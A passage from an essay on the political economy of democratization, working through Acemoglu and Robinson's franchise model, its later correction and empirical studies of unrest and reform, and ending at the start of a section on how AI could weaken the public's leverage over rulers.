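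The East German leaders knew that people were unhappy, but not how many would march or whether their own forces would obey. Better surveillance could improve their estimate of the turnout well before it made them certain of their forces' obedience. A ruler who learns early which district is angry can send police there, or grant its people a pay rise that he can later take back, before they discover how many others feel the same.

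## The commitment model of 2000 and its correction

In their 2000 paper on the franchise, Acemoglu and Robinson model why elites give away votes. Voters with below-average incomes tend to favour taxes on the rich, so an elite that extends the franchise accepts higher taxes for good, when it might have paid people off only for as long as the danger lasted. Acemoglu and Robinson worked out when a temporary payment would fail, building on the point that a pay rise the ruler can later take back is a bad bargain for people who expect to be weaker by then.

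Their model has two players, a rich elite and a poor majority. Everyone owns some capital, which stands for land, machines and skills, and lives on what it earns. The elite begins with all the formal power. Each period then runs as follows:

1. Both sides learn whether this is a crisis, in which the poor could gain by revolting, or a quiet period, in which a revolution would destroy all the capital. Crises come with probability q, whatever happened in the period before.
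2. The elite either extends the franchise or keeps power. If it keeps power, it sets a tax, and the government pays out the revenue in equal shares to everyone.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they don't revolt and they now have the vote, they set the tax.

In the 2000 model, a revolution in a crisis always succeeds. The rich lose everything, and the poor take over the fraction μ of the capital that survives. Once granted, the vote is permanent. Taxes can't rise above a certain rate without people moving their capital into less productive uses that the government can't tax, such as producing for themselves at home, and this puts a ceiling on taxes.

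In this model, the poor can threaten only to overthrow the elite. They live off their own capital and the elite earns nothing from their work, so the poor have nothing to withhold.

### What the poor can expect

Suppose 80 per cent of people are poor. Each poor person owns 1 unit of capital and each rich person owns 6, which makes the average 2. A unit of capital earns 1 per period in the market and 0.6 in untaxed uses, so the highest workable tax is 40 per cent. Half the capital survives a revolution (μ = 0.5), and everyone values income next period at 90 per cent of the same income now.

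If nothing changes, a poor person gets 1.00 per period. After a revolution, the poor share the remaining capital, worth 1 per head of the old population, so each gets 1.25. In a democracy the poor vote for the 40 per cent tax. Each keeps 0.6 of their own income and receives 0.8 from the government, for a total of 1.40.

In a crisis, the poor will revolt if the elite does nothing, because they would get 1.25 per period from a revolution and only 1.00 without one. The paper calls this the revolution constraint. The elite could keep power and tax everyone at 40 per cent for the duration of the crisis. The poor would then get 1.40 this period, the same as in a democracy. But once the crisis had passed, the elite would have no reason to go on paying. If no other crisis ever came, the poor would get 10.4 over the whole future, valued today, compared with 12.5 from a revolution and 14 from having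 the vote, so they would refuse the money and revolt. The elite therefore grants the vote, which costs each rich person 1.6 out of 6 every period but is far better for them than losing everything in a revolution.

The money is worth more if crises return, because the elite then has to pay again. Call the poor person's income per period S under the status quo, R after a revolution and D in a democracy, and let δ be the weight on the next period. Repeated transfers can prevent a revolution only if

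D − δ(1 − q)(D − S) ≥ R.

The amount subtracted on the left is what the poor lose by getting nothing in quiet periods. With the numbers above, the condition becomes 1.4 − 0.36(1 − q) ≥ 1.25, which holds if crises come in more than about 58 per cent of periods. If crises are rarer, the elite extends the franchise at the first one, according to the paper.

### How much strength the poor need

Strength enters the model through μ, which reflects how destructive the fight is. The poor always win, but they gain less from winning a more destructive fight, and a ruling group with better weapons can presumably make the fight more destructive.

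| Share of capital that survives (μ) | Poor person's income after revolution | Outcome in the 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Below 1.00 | The elite concedes nothing |
| 0.45 | 1.125 | Votes, unless crises come in more than 24% of periods |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | Votes, unless crises come in more than 58% of periods |
| 0.55 | 1.375 | Votes, unless crises come in more than 93% of periods |
| Above 0.56 | Above 1.40 | Revolution, because even the vote is worth less |

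Rulers extend the vote only when the challengers' strength falls within a fairly narrow range, between about 0.40 and 0.56. This resembles Paine's finding that rulers share power with challengers of middling strength. Near the bottom of the range, a single payment is enough to prevent a revolt even if no crisis ever returns.

The assumption that revolutions always succeed makes the poor look more dangerous than they would be in practice. If a revolt in the example has a 90 per cent chance of success and failed rebels lose everything they have, revolting is worth 1.125 a period on average, the same as when μ is 0.45 and success is certain. With an 80 per cent chance it is worth exactly 1.00, so the poor have no credible threat. They need better than four-to-one odds, much more than parity, because they have an income to lose and the fighting destroys half of what they are fighting for. If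 failed rebels went back to their old lives, any chance of success would be enough, as in Powell's model.

In this version of the theory, greater inequality makes the poor harder to buy off, much as greater strength does. If each rich person owned 4 units instead of 6, a revolution would leave the poor with 1.00, no more than they had before, and the elite would give them nothing. With 8 units, transfers alone would prevent a revolution only if crises came in more than 88 per cent of periods. With 10 units, a revolution would bring the poor 1.75 and the vote only 1.72, so even full democracy would not stop them from revolting.

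### Why a constant threat may win no votes

In the model, a well-organised working class that can threaten revolution most of the time may never get the vote. The threat is always about to return, so workers can believe the elite's promise to keep paying them and don't need the vote to secure the money.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Bismarck introduced social insurance in response to a strong socialist party, while Britain and France, where labour movements were weaker, extended the vote.

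The argument works only if better organisation makes crises more frequent without making the poor more dangerous in a crisis. A large socialist party probably does both. Suppose organising raises the frequency of crises from 30 to 40 per cent and μ from 0.45 to 0.50. Before, transfers were enough, since 30 per cent is above the threshold of 24. Afterwards the threshold is 58 per cent, and since 40 per cent is below it, the elite has to grant the vote. The model can thus explain why a strong labour movement gets either pensions or the vote, depending on which of two unobserved numbers rose more.

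Acemoglu and Robinson remark that social security is harder for governments to cut than other redistributive programmes, and ask whether those who introduced it wanted to commit to future redistribution. If Bismarck's pensions were hard to reverse, they partly secured future redistribution, as extending the vote would have. Germany would then be a weaker example of a promise that workers believed only because they could threaten again.

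Land is even harder to take back. In an extended version of the model, only people rich enough to pay a fixed cost can invest. A single large transfer may make the poor rich enough to do so. They then accumulate wealth on their own, inequality stops rising, and the elite may never need to democratize. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest South Korea and Taiwan as examples. South Korea's land reform of 1949 redistributed half of its farmland, and Taiwan's reforms of 1949 to 1953 about a quarter, when both governments feared communism. Neither country became a democracy until decades later.

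### The mistake in the proposition

Acemoglu and Robinson's main result, Proposition 1, is that the elite responds to a crisis by extending the vote below the threshold and by paying transfers above it. They later issued a correction to this result, which was in circulation by 2018. The gap is visible in the original equations, where they test whether the poor would accept transfers by assuming that the elite will also pay transfers, and never grant the vote, in all later crises. Yet in their own solution, the elite grants the vote in every crisis below the threshold. If the poor expected this, they would have less reason to revolt today, because they would get the vote in the next crisis anyway.

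Suppose that crises come in a quarter of periods, and measure each poor person's losses over the whole future against having the vote from now on. A revolution means a loss of 1.5. Receiving transfers in this and every later crisis, without ever voting, means a loss of 2.7, so the poor would revolt. Receiving transfers now and the vote at the next crisis means a loss of only about 0.83, so the poor would accept. The elite can therefore make the transfers now and postpone the vote. But at the next crisis it will want to postpone the vote again, and if the poor foresee this, they expect to lose 2.7 each and will revolt.

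The elite is certain to grant the vote in a crisis only if crises come in fewer than about 12 per cent of periods, because the next crisis is then too far off for the poor to wait for it. Between 12 and 58 per cent, the elite can neither always grant the vote nor always refuse it. The solution is in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. If crises come in a quarter of periods, the elite grants the vote in 36 per cent of crises and pays the full transfer in the rest. The poor respond to the transfer with revolution about 7 per cent of the time, and the elite is willing to grant the vote only because of this risk.

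The probabilities in the corrected model make more sense as each side's uncertainty about what the other will do than as a government choosing at random whether to extend the vote. In the original model, a revolution never happens if extending the vote could have prevented it. In the corrected model, about one crisis in 22 ends in revolution, even though both sides know how strong the poor are.

The problem arises because the elite can grant the vote only in full or not at all. The vote is worth 14 to the poor, more than the 12.5 they could get by fighting, so they have reason to wait for the next crisis. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020) replied to the correction in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* with a model in which the elite chooses how much representation to grant. They had already needed such a model for *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2016), a test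 on Russian districts, because representation in their data varied by degree (Broadstreet, *A Bit More about Theory in Historical Political Economy*).

The example shows why it helps to allow degrees of control. If the elite can let the poor control taxes in some share of quiet periods, and pays the full transfer in every crisis, it will grant just enough control to make the poor indifferent to revolution, now or at any later crisis. Nobody gains by waiting, because the next crisis is worth only the same 12.5, and neither side has to act at random.

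| Share of periods with a crisis | Chance of the vote at each crisis, 2000 version | The same, with the gap repaired | Quiet periods in which the poor must control taxes, if power is divisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Certain | Certain | 54% |
| 25% | Certain | 36% | 44% |
| 40% | Certain | 12% | 31% |
| 60% | None | None | None |

In the corrected model, it is still true that the more often the poor can threaten revolt, the less formal power they get. But more frequent crises also create more occasions for reform. In the 2000 version, the poor therefore get the vote sooner as crises become more frequent, until crises occur 58 per cent of the time. Above that threshold they never get it. In the corrected version, the chance of getting the vote in any given period rises until crises occur about 12 per cent of the time, then falls steadily to zero at 58 per cent. A comparison of countries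 with different amounts of unrest should therefore show a hump rather than a simple decline.

### One crowd, one promise, one vote

The model treats millions of poor people as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by assuming that the rebels can exclude anyone who stays home from the spoils, which gives each person a private reason to join. They admit that people might still stay home because they expect others to, but set that problem aside. The justification works well for land and jobs, which a new government can hand out to its supporters, but poorly for something like free speech.

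Spoils also change how repression works. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr, in *Rebel Motivations and Repression*, point out that successful rebels must divide material rewards among themselves. If the police frighten some people away, those who remain can expect larger shares, which partly offsets their lower chance of winning. Rebels who want the satisfaction of taking part get no larger reward when others drop out, so repression reduces their numbers more.

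The model includes something like the collective action problem through q, since Acemoglu and Robinson allow that crises may be rare because the poor are unorganised. But the elite in the model always learns of the danger in time to make an offer, whereas the shah of Iran did not.

The threshold of 58 per cent also depends on whether the two sides can take past behaviour into account. Acemoglu and Robinson first restrict both sides to strategies that depend only on the present situation, so an elite gains nothing from having paid the poor for years. In an appendix they drop this restriction. The elite can then pay something in quiet periods too, because it knows that if it stops, the poor will insist on the vote at the next crisis. Their condition puts the threshold in the example at about 15 per cent. A ruling group that cares about its reputation can thus keep power in many situations where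 it would give it up in the basic model.

In the model, extending the vote to only some people achieves nothing unless it makes the poor a majority of voters, because otherwise the rich still set the taxes. Britain's 1832 Reform Act, the first case in the paper, left more than four-fifths of men without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to deal with reform in stages, and they later did so, but the simple version does not explain what the labourers who burned the hayricks were supposed to gain. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpret the statements by Earl Grey that they quote as support. The choice of Britain as the leading case depends partly on what Grey meant, though the mathematics does not.

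### When the rich can take the vote back

Acemoglu and Robinson knew that the right to vote can be taken away. They argued in 2000 that this is hard to do once parties have formed, and left coups to another paper. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) adds coups to the model and now treats crises as recessions, when people have less income to lose in the disruption. A recession gives the poor a chance to threaten revolution against an elite, and gives the rich a chance to overthrow a democracy.

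A democratic majority then has a commitment problem of its own. It would like to promise low taxes in return for being left in power, but it will want to raise them again when the recession is over. In the earlier example, crises occur in a quarter of periods. If the rich get a single chance to stage a coup and take it, each of them escapes the tax of 1.6 until the next crisis, a saving worth about 4.9. A coup that would cost each rich person more than that is no threat. If it would cost between 3.3 and 4.9, the majority can prevent it by suspending the tax for one period. If it would cost less than 3.3, the suspension is not enough and the coup goes ahead.

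More inequality means higher taxes under democracy, so the rich gain more from a coup. Very unequal countries can therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson read Argentina this way, where coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976. A land reform could end the cycle by leaving less to tax, but the rich may stage a coup before it takes effect. The paper's examples are Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

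Coups also weaken the argument that the vote works as a commitment. If the poor know that the rich may take the vote back in the next recession, it is worth less than 14 to them, and if its value falls below 12.5, it no longer prevents a revolution. The vote can be worth having without being permanent, as long as it outlasts the crisis that produced it.

### Repression, and whether inequality helps

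The 2000 model also leaves out repression, which rulers have often tried first. Suppose the elite can put down any revolt, at some cost to each of its members. If crises come in one period out of ten, a rich person would rather lose a whole period's income at every crisis than grant the vote, because the vote costs 1.6 in every period and repression costs something only in crises. Rare crises make the elite's promises unbelievable, as the model requires, but they also lower the average cost of repression.

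In practice, troops may refuse to shoot, or may fight and lose. If repression costs each rich person only 1 at every crisis but fails about one time in seven, the elite does slightly better by granting the vote. If the elite then made its forces reliable enough to fail only one time in twenty, it would go back to repression, even though the poor would be as numerous and as angry as before.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), an elite can respond to a threat with repression, concessions or democracy. It democratizes when repression is too costly and nobody believes its promises. Their short article *Democratization or repression?* (2000), published in the same year as their original model, also considers the possibility that a small concession makes a regime look weak and leads people to demand more. Takagi (2019) describes an Acemoglu and Robinson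 model from 2000 in which a regime can be tough, flexible or weak. When the poor can't tell which kind they face, an elite may have to choose between force and full democracy because anything in between would encourage revolt.

In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the political scientist Carles Boix argues that the rich weigh the taxes they would pay in a democracy against the cost of repressing the poor. Greater equality makes democracy more likely, since voters who are not much poorer than average have less to gain from heavy taxes. Mobile wealth also makes democracy more likely, because its owners can move it abroad if the government taxes it too heavily. The poor influence the outcome mainly by organising, which raises the cost of repressing them. Where wealth is unequal and can't move, Boix expects either harsh dictatorship or, if the poor are strong enough, revolution and civil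 war.

In the running example, suppose that repressing the poor costs each rich person 2 every period. If each rich person owns 5 units of capital, the vote costs them 1.28, so they grant it. If each owns 8, it costs 2.24, so they repress. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model, inequality instead appears to bring the vote nearer, but only because the elite cannot repress.

The disagreement is even clearer when wealth is mobile. If capital beyond the tax collector's reach earns 0.7 instead of 0.6, the highest workable tax falls to 30 per cent. The cost of democracy to an owner of 8 units falls to 1.68, so Boix's elite would now concede. But the vote would bring each poor person only 1.42, less than the 1.50 they could get from a revolution, so a concession the rich can easily afford may be too small to settle the conflict. The result depends partly on whether capital can escape revolutionaries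 as easily as it escapes taxes, because revolution would then be worth less too.

In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy is most likely to emerge at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor have little reason to revolt in a very equal country and the rich have strong reasons to repress them in a very unequal one. Their examples are Singapore, where a fairly contented population has put little pressure on the ruling party, and South Africa, where the white minority repressed the majority for decades and gave way only when repression became too damaging to its own interests. Landowners also have more to fear from democracy than factory owners do, because a government can easily tax or redistribute land. Factory owners depend on workers, so they lose more when repression disrupts production.

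Both theories treat elections as a way to divide wealth between the rich and the poor. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) removes redistribution, commitment and any threat of rebellion by citizens, and finds that elections can still emerge because members of the elite do better by competing for office than by sharing power in other ways. Such elections would require some balance of strength among the rulers, but not between the rulers and the public. They could therefore survive a large fall in the public's ability to revolt, though the model gives no reason to expect the public to benefit from them.

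## Testing the theory against two centuries of reform

If members of a ruling group can hold elections for reasons of their own, an election alone doesn't show that they felt threatened. Researchers have therefore examined past reforms to see whether there was a threat, how constant it was, and whether the rulers were responding to it. They have mostly counted riots, strikes and revolutions, which measure unrest rather than strength. A population may riot every year with no hope of winning, or never need to riot because it could win easily.

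### Does unrest come before reform?

Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, collected franchise extensions from around the world, going back to the first representative institutions. According to Treisman, he analysed 348 of them and found that extensions were more frequent after unrest. Przeworski concludes that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it. But his figures on strikes, riots and demonstrations start only after the First World War, when much of western Europe had already given all men the vote. A study by Wonik Kim (2007) goes back to 1880 and links strikes to reform in 12 western European countries.

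Local strikes are a doubtful measure of threat because whatever causes them may also cause the reform, as Aidt and Jensen (2011) argue in *Workers of the World, Unite!*. A new industry, for instance, can bring a city both workers who strike and factory owners who want more say in government. Kim's result does not hold up when the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries or for events that affected all of them at once.

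Aidt and Jensen measured the threat by revolutions in other countries instead. For example, nobody in England caused the Paris revolution of July 1830, which English newspapers reported on 3 August. In the later version of their paper, Aidt and Jensen (2014) use a model to explain how such news could lead to reform. In their model, neither rulers nor subjects know whether conditions favour a revolt. After a successful revolution in a neighbouring country, both conclude that they do. The subjects become willing to rise, and the rulers either extend the vote or repress, whichever leaves them better off. A failed revolution abroad can be more dangerous for everyone, because it may encourage the subjects enough to revolt without alarming the rulers enough to act first.

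Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 biggest for their main estimates. An event counted if, for at least a month, two armed blocs with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state. In the 12 western European countries with the best data, one more such event was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform that year. For a country that otherwise had a 5 per cent chance of reform, that would mean a chance of about 8 per cent.

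Nearby revolutions had larger effects. In one estimate, a revolution 500 kilometres away was associated with a gain of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for one 1,500 kilometres away. The response was also weaker in more unequal countries, though inequality data exist for only some countries. This result fits Boix's argument that the rich concede more readily when democracy would cost them less better than it fits the original commitment model.

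Fear is hard to separate from other influences in a year like 1848, because news of revolution and liberal ideas reached every European country at about the same time. When Aidt and Jensen control for whatever all countries had in common in a given year, they can identify the effect only from differences in distance. The estimate then shrinks a little and becomes only weakly significant. They also counted liberal writers living in each country or exiled from it, who made no detectable difference. To explain away the main result, unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones. A real effect is therefore likely, though it could come from hope among the opposition as well as fear among the rulers.

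In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats that supporters of reform won in the 1831 election. Reformers did better near the riots, so labourers with no vote had apparently influenced the 344,000 men who had one. Those labourers threatened barns and threshing machines, but nobody expected them to capture London.

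In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck later studied how MPs voted on Grey's first reform bill, which survived in the Commons by 302 to 301 on 22 March 1831. They found that peaceful agitation and public support for reform made MPs more likely to vote for the bill, as did the prospect of extra seats for their county. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside had no detectable effect. Because the majority was a single vote, almost any of these influences could have decided the result.

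Investors' behaviour is evidence of how seriously they took the threat, because they had money at stake and, unlike politicians, no public case to make. In 2015 Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt examined yields on British government bonds, which rise when investors think the debt has become riskier. Yields rose before the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884 and fell afterwards, but they also fell after the government had faced down the Chartists. Investors apparently thought the danger was real and were content for either reform or repression to end it. They worried about deadlock in Parliament as well as riots.

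Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found in 2011 that drops in rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa, which temporarily hurt farming economies, tended to precede moves towards democracy. This supports the idea that a brief opportunity can be enough, as the model with recessions implies. But a drought also reduces a ruler's revenue, so he may concede because he can no longer pay his supporters, even if the public is no more dangerous than before.

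### Votes that nobody had to fight for

Most campaigns for women's suffrage never threatened a revolution, so they show how rulers extend the vote without that threat. Przeworski finds that electoral calculation explains votes for women better than revolutionary threats do. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, reports that 44 per cent of countries that enfranchised women did so gradually, after some men already had the vote. In those countries, politicians supported the change when they faced competition and believed women would, on average, vote for their party. In another 28 per cent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage.

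In 2005, Humberto Llavador and Robert Oxoby had proposed a similar explanation for why working men got the vote. When industrialists and landowners compete for control of the government, the industrialists may enfranchise workers who share their interest in industrial growth. Britain's 1884 reform partly fits this explanation. Joseph Chamberlain, a colleague of Prime Minister William Gladstone, believed that giving rural householders the vote would win the Liberals the next election. But demonstrations in the countryside had also alarmed some members of Parliament, so the reform can also count as evidence for the theory that ruling groups give up power under threat.

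Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, argue that Britain's elite allowed reform, seemingly against its own interests, because a large electorate changes what politicians spend money on. Suppose a politician has £1,000 to win over a town, and can either hand it out to voters or build a drain worth £3 to each resident. If only 100 people vote, he does better to give each of them £10. If 1,000 people vote, he can give each only £1, so he builds the drain. Members of the elite who want drains and gain little from patronage therefore have a reason to extend the vote even when the poor pose no threat.

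Przeworski's worldwide data give this explanation weak support at best. Treisman thinks it may fit early nineteenth-century Britain and the Ottoman constitution of 1876, whose chief author, Midhat Pasha, wanted a parliament to stop the palace from wasting public money. Treisman found few other examples.

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that pressure for democracy comes mainly from people who are getting rich but lack political power. Merchants and manufacturers fear that an unchecked ruler will take their wealth, so they press for a parliament that can stop him. Ansell and Samuels therefore expect democracy to follow when new industries widen the gap in incomes, but not when a few families own most of the land. In this account, the main threat to the ruler is this small group rather than the poor. Its members can fund an opposition or withhold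 investment, and the ruler may find them hard to replace.

### What constant unrest won Russia's peasants

In the commitment model, a group gains less formal power when the threat it poses is more constant, whereas most other theories of unrest and reform imply the opposite. Dower and colleagues tested this on Russia. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, and in 1864 he set up elected local assemblies called zemstvos in 34 of European Russia's 50 provinces.

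The zemstvos could raise taxes and spend the money on services such as schools and health care. Landowners, urban property owners and peasant communities each elected a fixed share of the members, and officials in St Petersburg set the shares separately for each district. Peasants received 41 per cent of the seats on average, but their share ranged from 15 to 69 per cent, and they had a majority in only 8 of the 365 districts. Even without a majority, peasants benefited from holding seats, as zemstvos with more peasant members taxed the nobility more and spent more on public services.

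Dower and colleagues measured how constant the threat was in each district by the share of years from 1851 to 1863 in which a Soviet-era chronicle records a peasant disturbance there. In a simple comparison, peasants' share of seats was slightly lower where unrest was more frequent, by about one percentage point between a fairly quiet district and a fairly restless one.

The chronicle misses many disturbances and includes some that frightened nobody, and these errors can make a real link look weak. A second estimate therefore uses only the part of the unrest that the extent of serfdom could predict. Districts with more serfs had more unrest, and how many serfs a district had depended partly on where earlier tsars had given land to nobles. On this estimate, going from a fairly quiet district to a fairly restless one cut the peasants' share of seats from 48 to 38 per cent. Another estimate,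 using the local mix of religions, gave a similar but much less precise result.

The larger estimate is right only if serfdom affected the allocation of seats only through unrest, but officials might also have thought former serfs unfit to govern. Dower and colleagues reply that officials saw the peasantry as a single group, and that the result survives when they control for the number of village schools. Still, the two estimates differ about tenfold, and detailed records of the council that allocated the seats have not survived. The best remaining evidence comes from individual districts. In turbulent Solikamsk, officials gave the landed gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In two peaceful districts of Kazan province with a similar number of nobles, they let the peasants dominate.

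The finding on seats fits the model, but the data on schools do not. If a constant threat secures continued benefits, Russia's most restless peasants should have received many of them, especially in districts with no zemstvo, where the threat was all they had. Dower and colleagues looked at the number of new village schools between 1860 and 1880 in 488 districts, 123 of which had no zemstvo. Among those 123, districts with more unrest had fewer new schools, and this link was weaker in districts with a zemstvo.

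So the restless peasants seem to have received less of both. Dower and colleagues think officials may have feared that seats would give rebels access to state institutions and lead to more rebellion, as emancipation had in 1861. The central government also paid for most of the troops, so it may have wanted local nobles in charge to keep order. Both explanations depend on the ruler expecting to win. Russian peasants could burn a manor house, but they had little prospect of defeating the army, and the study measures how often they rebelled, not their chances of success. When a ruler can put down every rebellion, frequent unrest may be a reason to keep people out of power.

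### Did rulers choose to concede?

A statistical link between unrest and reform does not show what rulers were thinking. The political scientist David Art looked for direct evidence of fear in 16 Western democratizations of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to Treisman, Art found significant evidence that fear of revolution prompted wider voting rights in only 2 of them and ambiguous evidence in 3 more. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied 78 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008 and found that about half took place during conflicts over the distribution of wealth. They did not test whether rulers introduced democracy to make a promise of redistribution believable.

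Art's count does not necessarily contradict Aidt and Jensen's finding. A foreign revolution that raises the chance of reform from 5 to 8 per cent increases it by more than half, but most reforms still have other causes. Ministers also had reason to hide their fear, since admitting it would have encouraged the crowd.

Treisman made the broadest attempt to answer the question from historical evidence. He began with 316 episodes since 1800 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization, and discarded 46 that matched no identifiable reform. He summarized each of the other 270 using sources such as histories, memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables. He then rated how well each of five theories of deliberate choice fitted the evidence, on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes", and counted only the top two ratings as a fit.

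To test the commitment theory, he looked for mass protests with economic demands, followed by the poor gaining the right to vote, redistribution and an end to the protests. The rich also had to leave the new arrangement in place for a while. The table shows his results, averaged over the eight definitions.

| Why the ruling group chose to share power | Share of cases that fit |
|---|---|
| To make redistribution believable and prevent revolution | 5% |
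| To motivate citizens to fight | 5% |
| To win votes against a rival party | 5% |
| To reduce patronage | 2% |
| To end a stalemate between rival groups | 16% |
| At least one of these | 29% |

The total ranges from 22 to 39 per cent, depending on the definition of democratization. Only South Africa in 1994 got the top rating for the commitment theory, although protest or other popular mobilization preceded at least three-quarters of cases. Treisman found that the protests were often about something else, such as a stolen election or a lost war, and that new governments often did not redistribute to the protesters. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) noted that in several Western countries inequality peaked around the time the vote spread and then fell. That fits redistribution by new voters, but mass education or changing demand for labour could have produced the same pattern.

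Treisman concluded that a mistake by the rulers had probably helped bring about democracy in 67 to 85 per cent of the cases, again depending on the definition. He counts a choice as a mistake if another feasible one would have served the ruler better, whether or not the ruler could have known it. He lists ten kinds of mistake. In 1848, for instance, Louis-Philippe of France rejected Adolphe Thiers's plea to add even 50,000 voters to the rolls, and lost his throne. General Pinochet of Chile called a referendum in 1988 because he was sure he would win. Rulers misjudged an election or referendum in roughly a quarter of cases, and used violent repression that backfired in about as many.

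Louis-Philippe's fall undermines only part of the theory. As the theory implies, the people of Paris were strong enough to overthrow him and a small concession might have saved him, but he did not see this in time. Many of Treisman's cases are similar. By some definitions, nearly half of all democratizations came after outsiders had forced the rulers out. These cases are evidence that the challengers were strong, but not that rulers share power to avoid a fight.

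Treisman's test makes mistakes easier to find than deliberate choices. A theory of deliberate choice has to match several facts about a case, but one mistake of any of the ten kinds is enough to count the case as democratization by mistake. If a reader found each kind in a tenth of cases by chance, independently of the others, they would find at least one in 65 per cent of cases. Treisman replies that about two-thirds of the rulers who made mistakes made two or more, so most cases would keep their classification even if he were wrong about one mistake. A research assistant who separately coded 14 of the cases largely agreed with him, though using the same sources.

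A more serious problem is that Treisman studied only countries that democratized. Rulers who stay in power also misjudge elections and shoot protesters, and unless we know how often, we cannot tell how much such mistakes raise the chance of democracy. Treisman accepts that his cases provide little evidence on this and makes no general causal claim. His sample also omits rulers who met a threat with money and kept control, as Bismarck did in the 1880s, so it cannot fully support a theory of when rulers pay, repress or share power.

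Mistakes are also hard to identify in hindsight. Treisman does not count a sensible gamble that failed as a mistake, but historians who know that a gamble failed cannot easily tell whether it was sensible. A ruler who underestimates the challengers and offers them too little has made a mistake by Treisman's definition, but Fearon's theory of bargaining already allows for such mistakes.

Other scholars read the same two centuries differently. In *Shock to the System* (2021), Michael Miller finds that more than nine in ten transitions to democracy since 1800 either followed a violent shock, such as a coup or a war, or came when an established ruling party allowed free elections and later regained power through them. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong, in *From Development to Democracy* (2022), emphasize strong ruling parties, especially in Asia. Taiwan's Nationalists, for example, opened up the political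 system in the late 1980s and held the presidency until 2000. A party that expects to win free elections gives up little by holding them, so some rulers share power because they are far more popular than their opponents. Having far better weapons would not give them the same reason to share it.

### The fear of 1917

The Russian Revolution frightened ruling groups in countries where workers could already vote. In *Reforming to Survive* (2023), Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen find that countries facing a greater revolutionary threat expanded social policies more, and that some of the differences lasted for decades. They measure the threat partly by whether a country's labour movement had representatives at the 1919 meeting of the Comintern, the organization that the Bolsheviks founded to spread revolution.

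They examine Norway in detail. All Norwegian men had been able to vote since 1898 and all women since 1913. The Labour Party joined the Comintern in 1919, and that year parliament limited the working day to eight hours. Workers who already had the vote could evidently still gain by frightening their opponents. Like Bismarck's pensions, the new policies outlived the threat. Representation at the meeting is a rough measure of danger, because many delegates were foreigners who already lived in Russia, and a link with Moscow is better evidence of a movement's aims than of its chances of winning.

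Italy had a similar scare, but it ended very differently. In *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (2022), Acemoglu and three colleagues compared Italian towns by how many men they had lost in the First World War. In 1919, towns with more deaths gave more votes to the Socialists, who had opposed the war. This extra support led to more Fascist branches and violence, and to more Fascist votes in 1924. The extra Fascist votes came from the right, and landowners' associations played an important part. The fear that helped Norwegian workers get a shorter working day thus led many Italians to support people who beat up trade unionists. This may be partly because the Fascist squads offered landowners a cheap form of repression.

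### Counting soldiers and strikers

These studies measure threat by riots, foreign revolutions, votes for socialists or ties with Moscow. Such measures show how worried a ruling group might have been, but not how a fight would have ended. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo came closer to measuring the latter in *Coercive Capacity and the Prospects for Democratization* (2012). They measured a ruler's ability to repress by the size of the country's armed forces relative to its population, and found that dictatorships with relatively larger forces were less likely to become democratic.

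Andreski's military participation ratio is almost the same measure, but he expected a higher ratio to bring more equality, other things being equal. Albertus and Menaldo's result suggests that in recent dictatorships a large army has mostly been a means of control. But a count of soldiers can't show whether they would fire on a crowd, which often decides the outcome. Aidt and Jensen instead measured the share of public spending that went to police and defence. Governments that spent a larger share on these extended the vote somewhat less, as one would expect, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

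*Who Revolts?* (2019), by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, measures the challengers' side more directly by recording which social groups dominated mass opposition campaigns around the world from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow when industrial workers or the urban middle classes dominated, with the clearest result for industrial workers. Peasants are often more numerous, but factory workers live close together, have unions and can stop production. This fits the idea that rulers give up power when challengers can threaten to withhold labour, although countries with many factory workers also tend to be richer and better educated, which may help democracy in other ways.

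The clearest cases of rough parity are Treisman's stalemates. The political scientist Dankwart Rustow argued in 1970 that democracy begins as a compromise after a long struggle that neither side can win. His account fits 16 per cent of Treisman's cases, more than any of the other four theories of deliberate choice. These cases include Sweden's reform of 1911, Uruguay in 1984 and Poland in 1989. But the two sides in a stalemate need not be equal in force. Poland's Communists had the army and the police, while the trade union Solidarity had the public support that the government wanted for painful price rises. Treisman did not look for stalemates that ended in partition, in one side's victory or in another decade of fighting, so we do not know how often a deadlock leads to shared power.

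## How AI could weaken the public's leverage

Every ruler in these cases needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes or carry weapons. Several writers have asked what would happen if AI systems could do most of this instead. No government has yet been in that position, so the writers' main claims are forecasts, and the theories behind those forecasts only partly fit the past.

### From a doubtful trend to a loss of leverage

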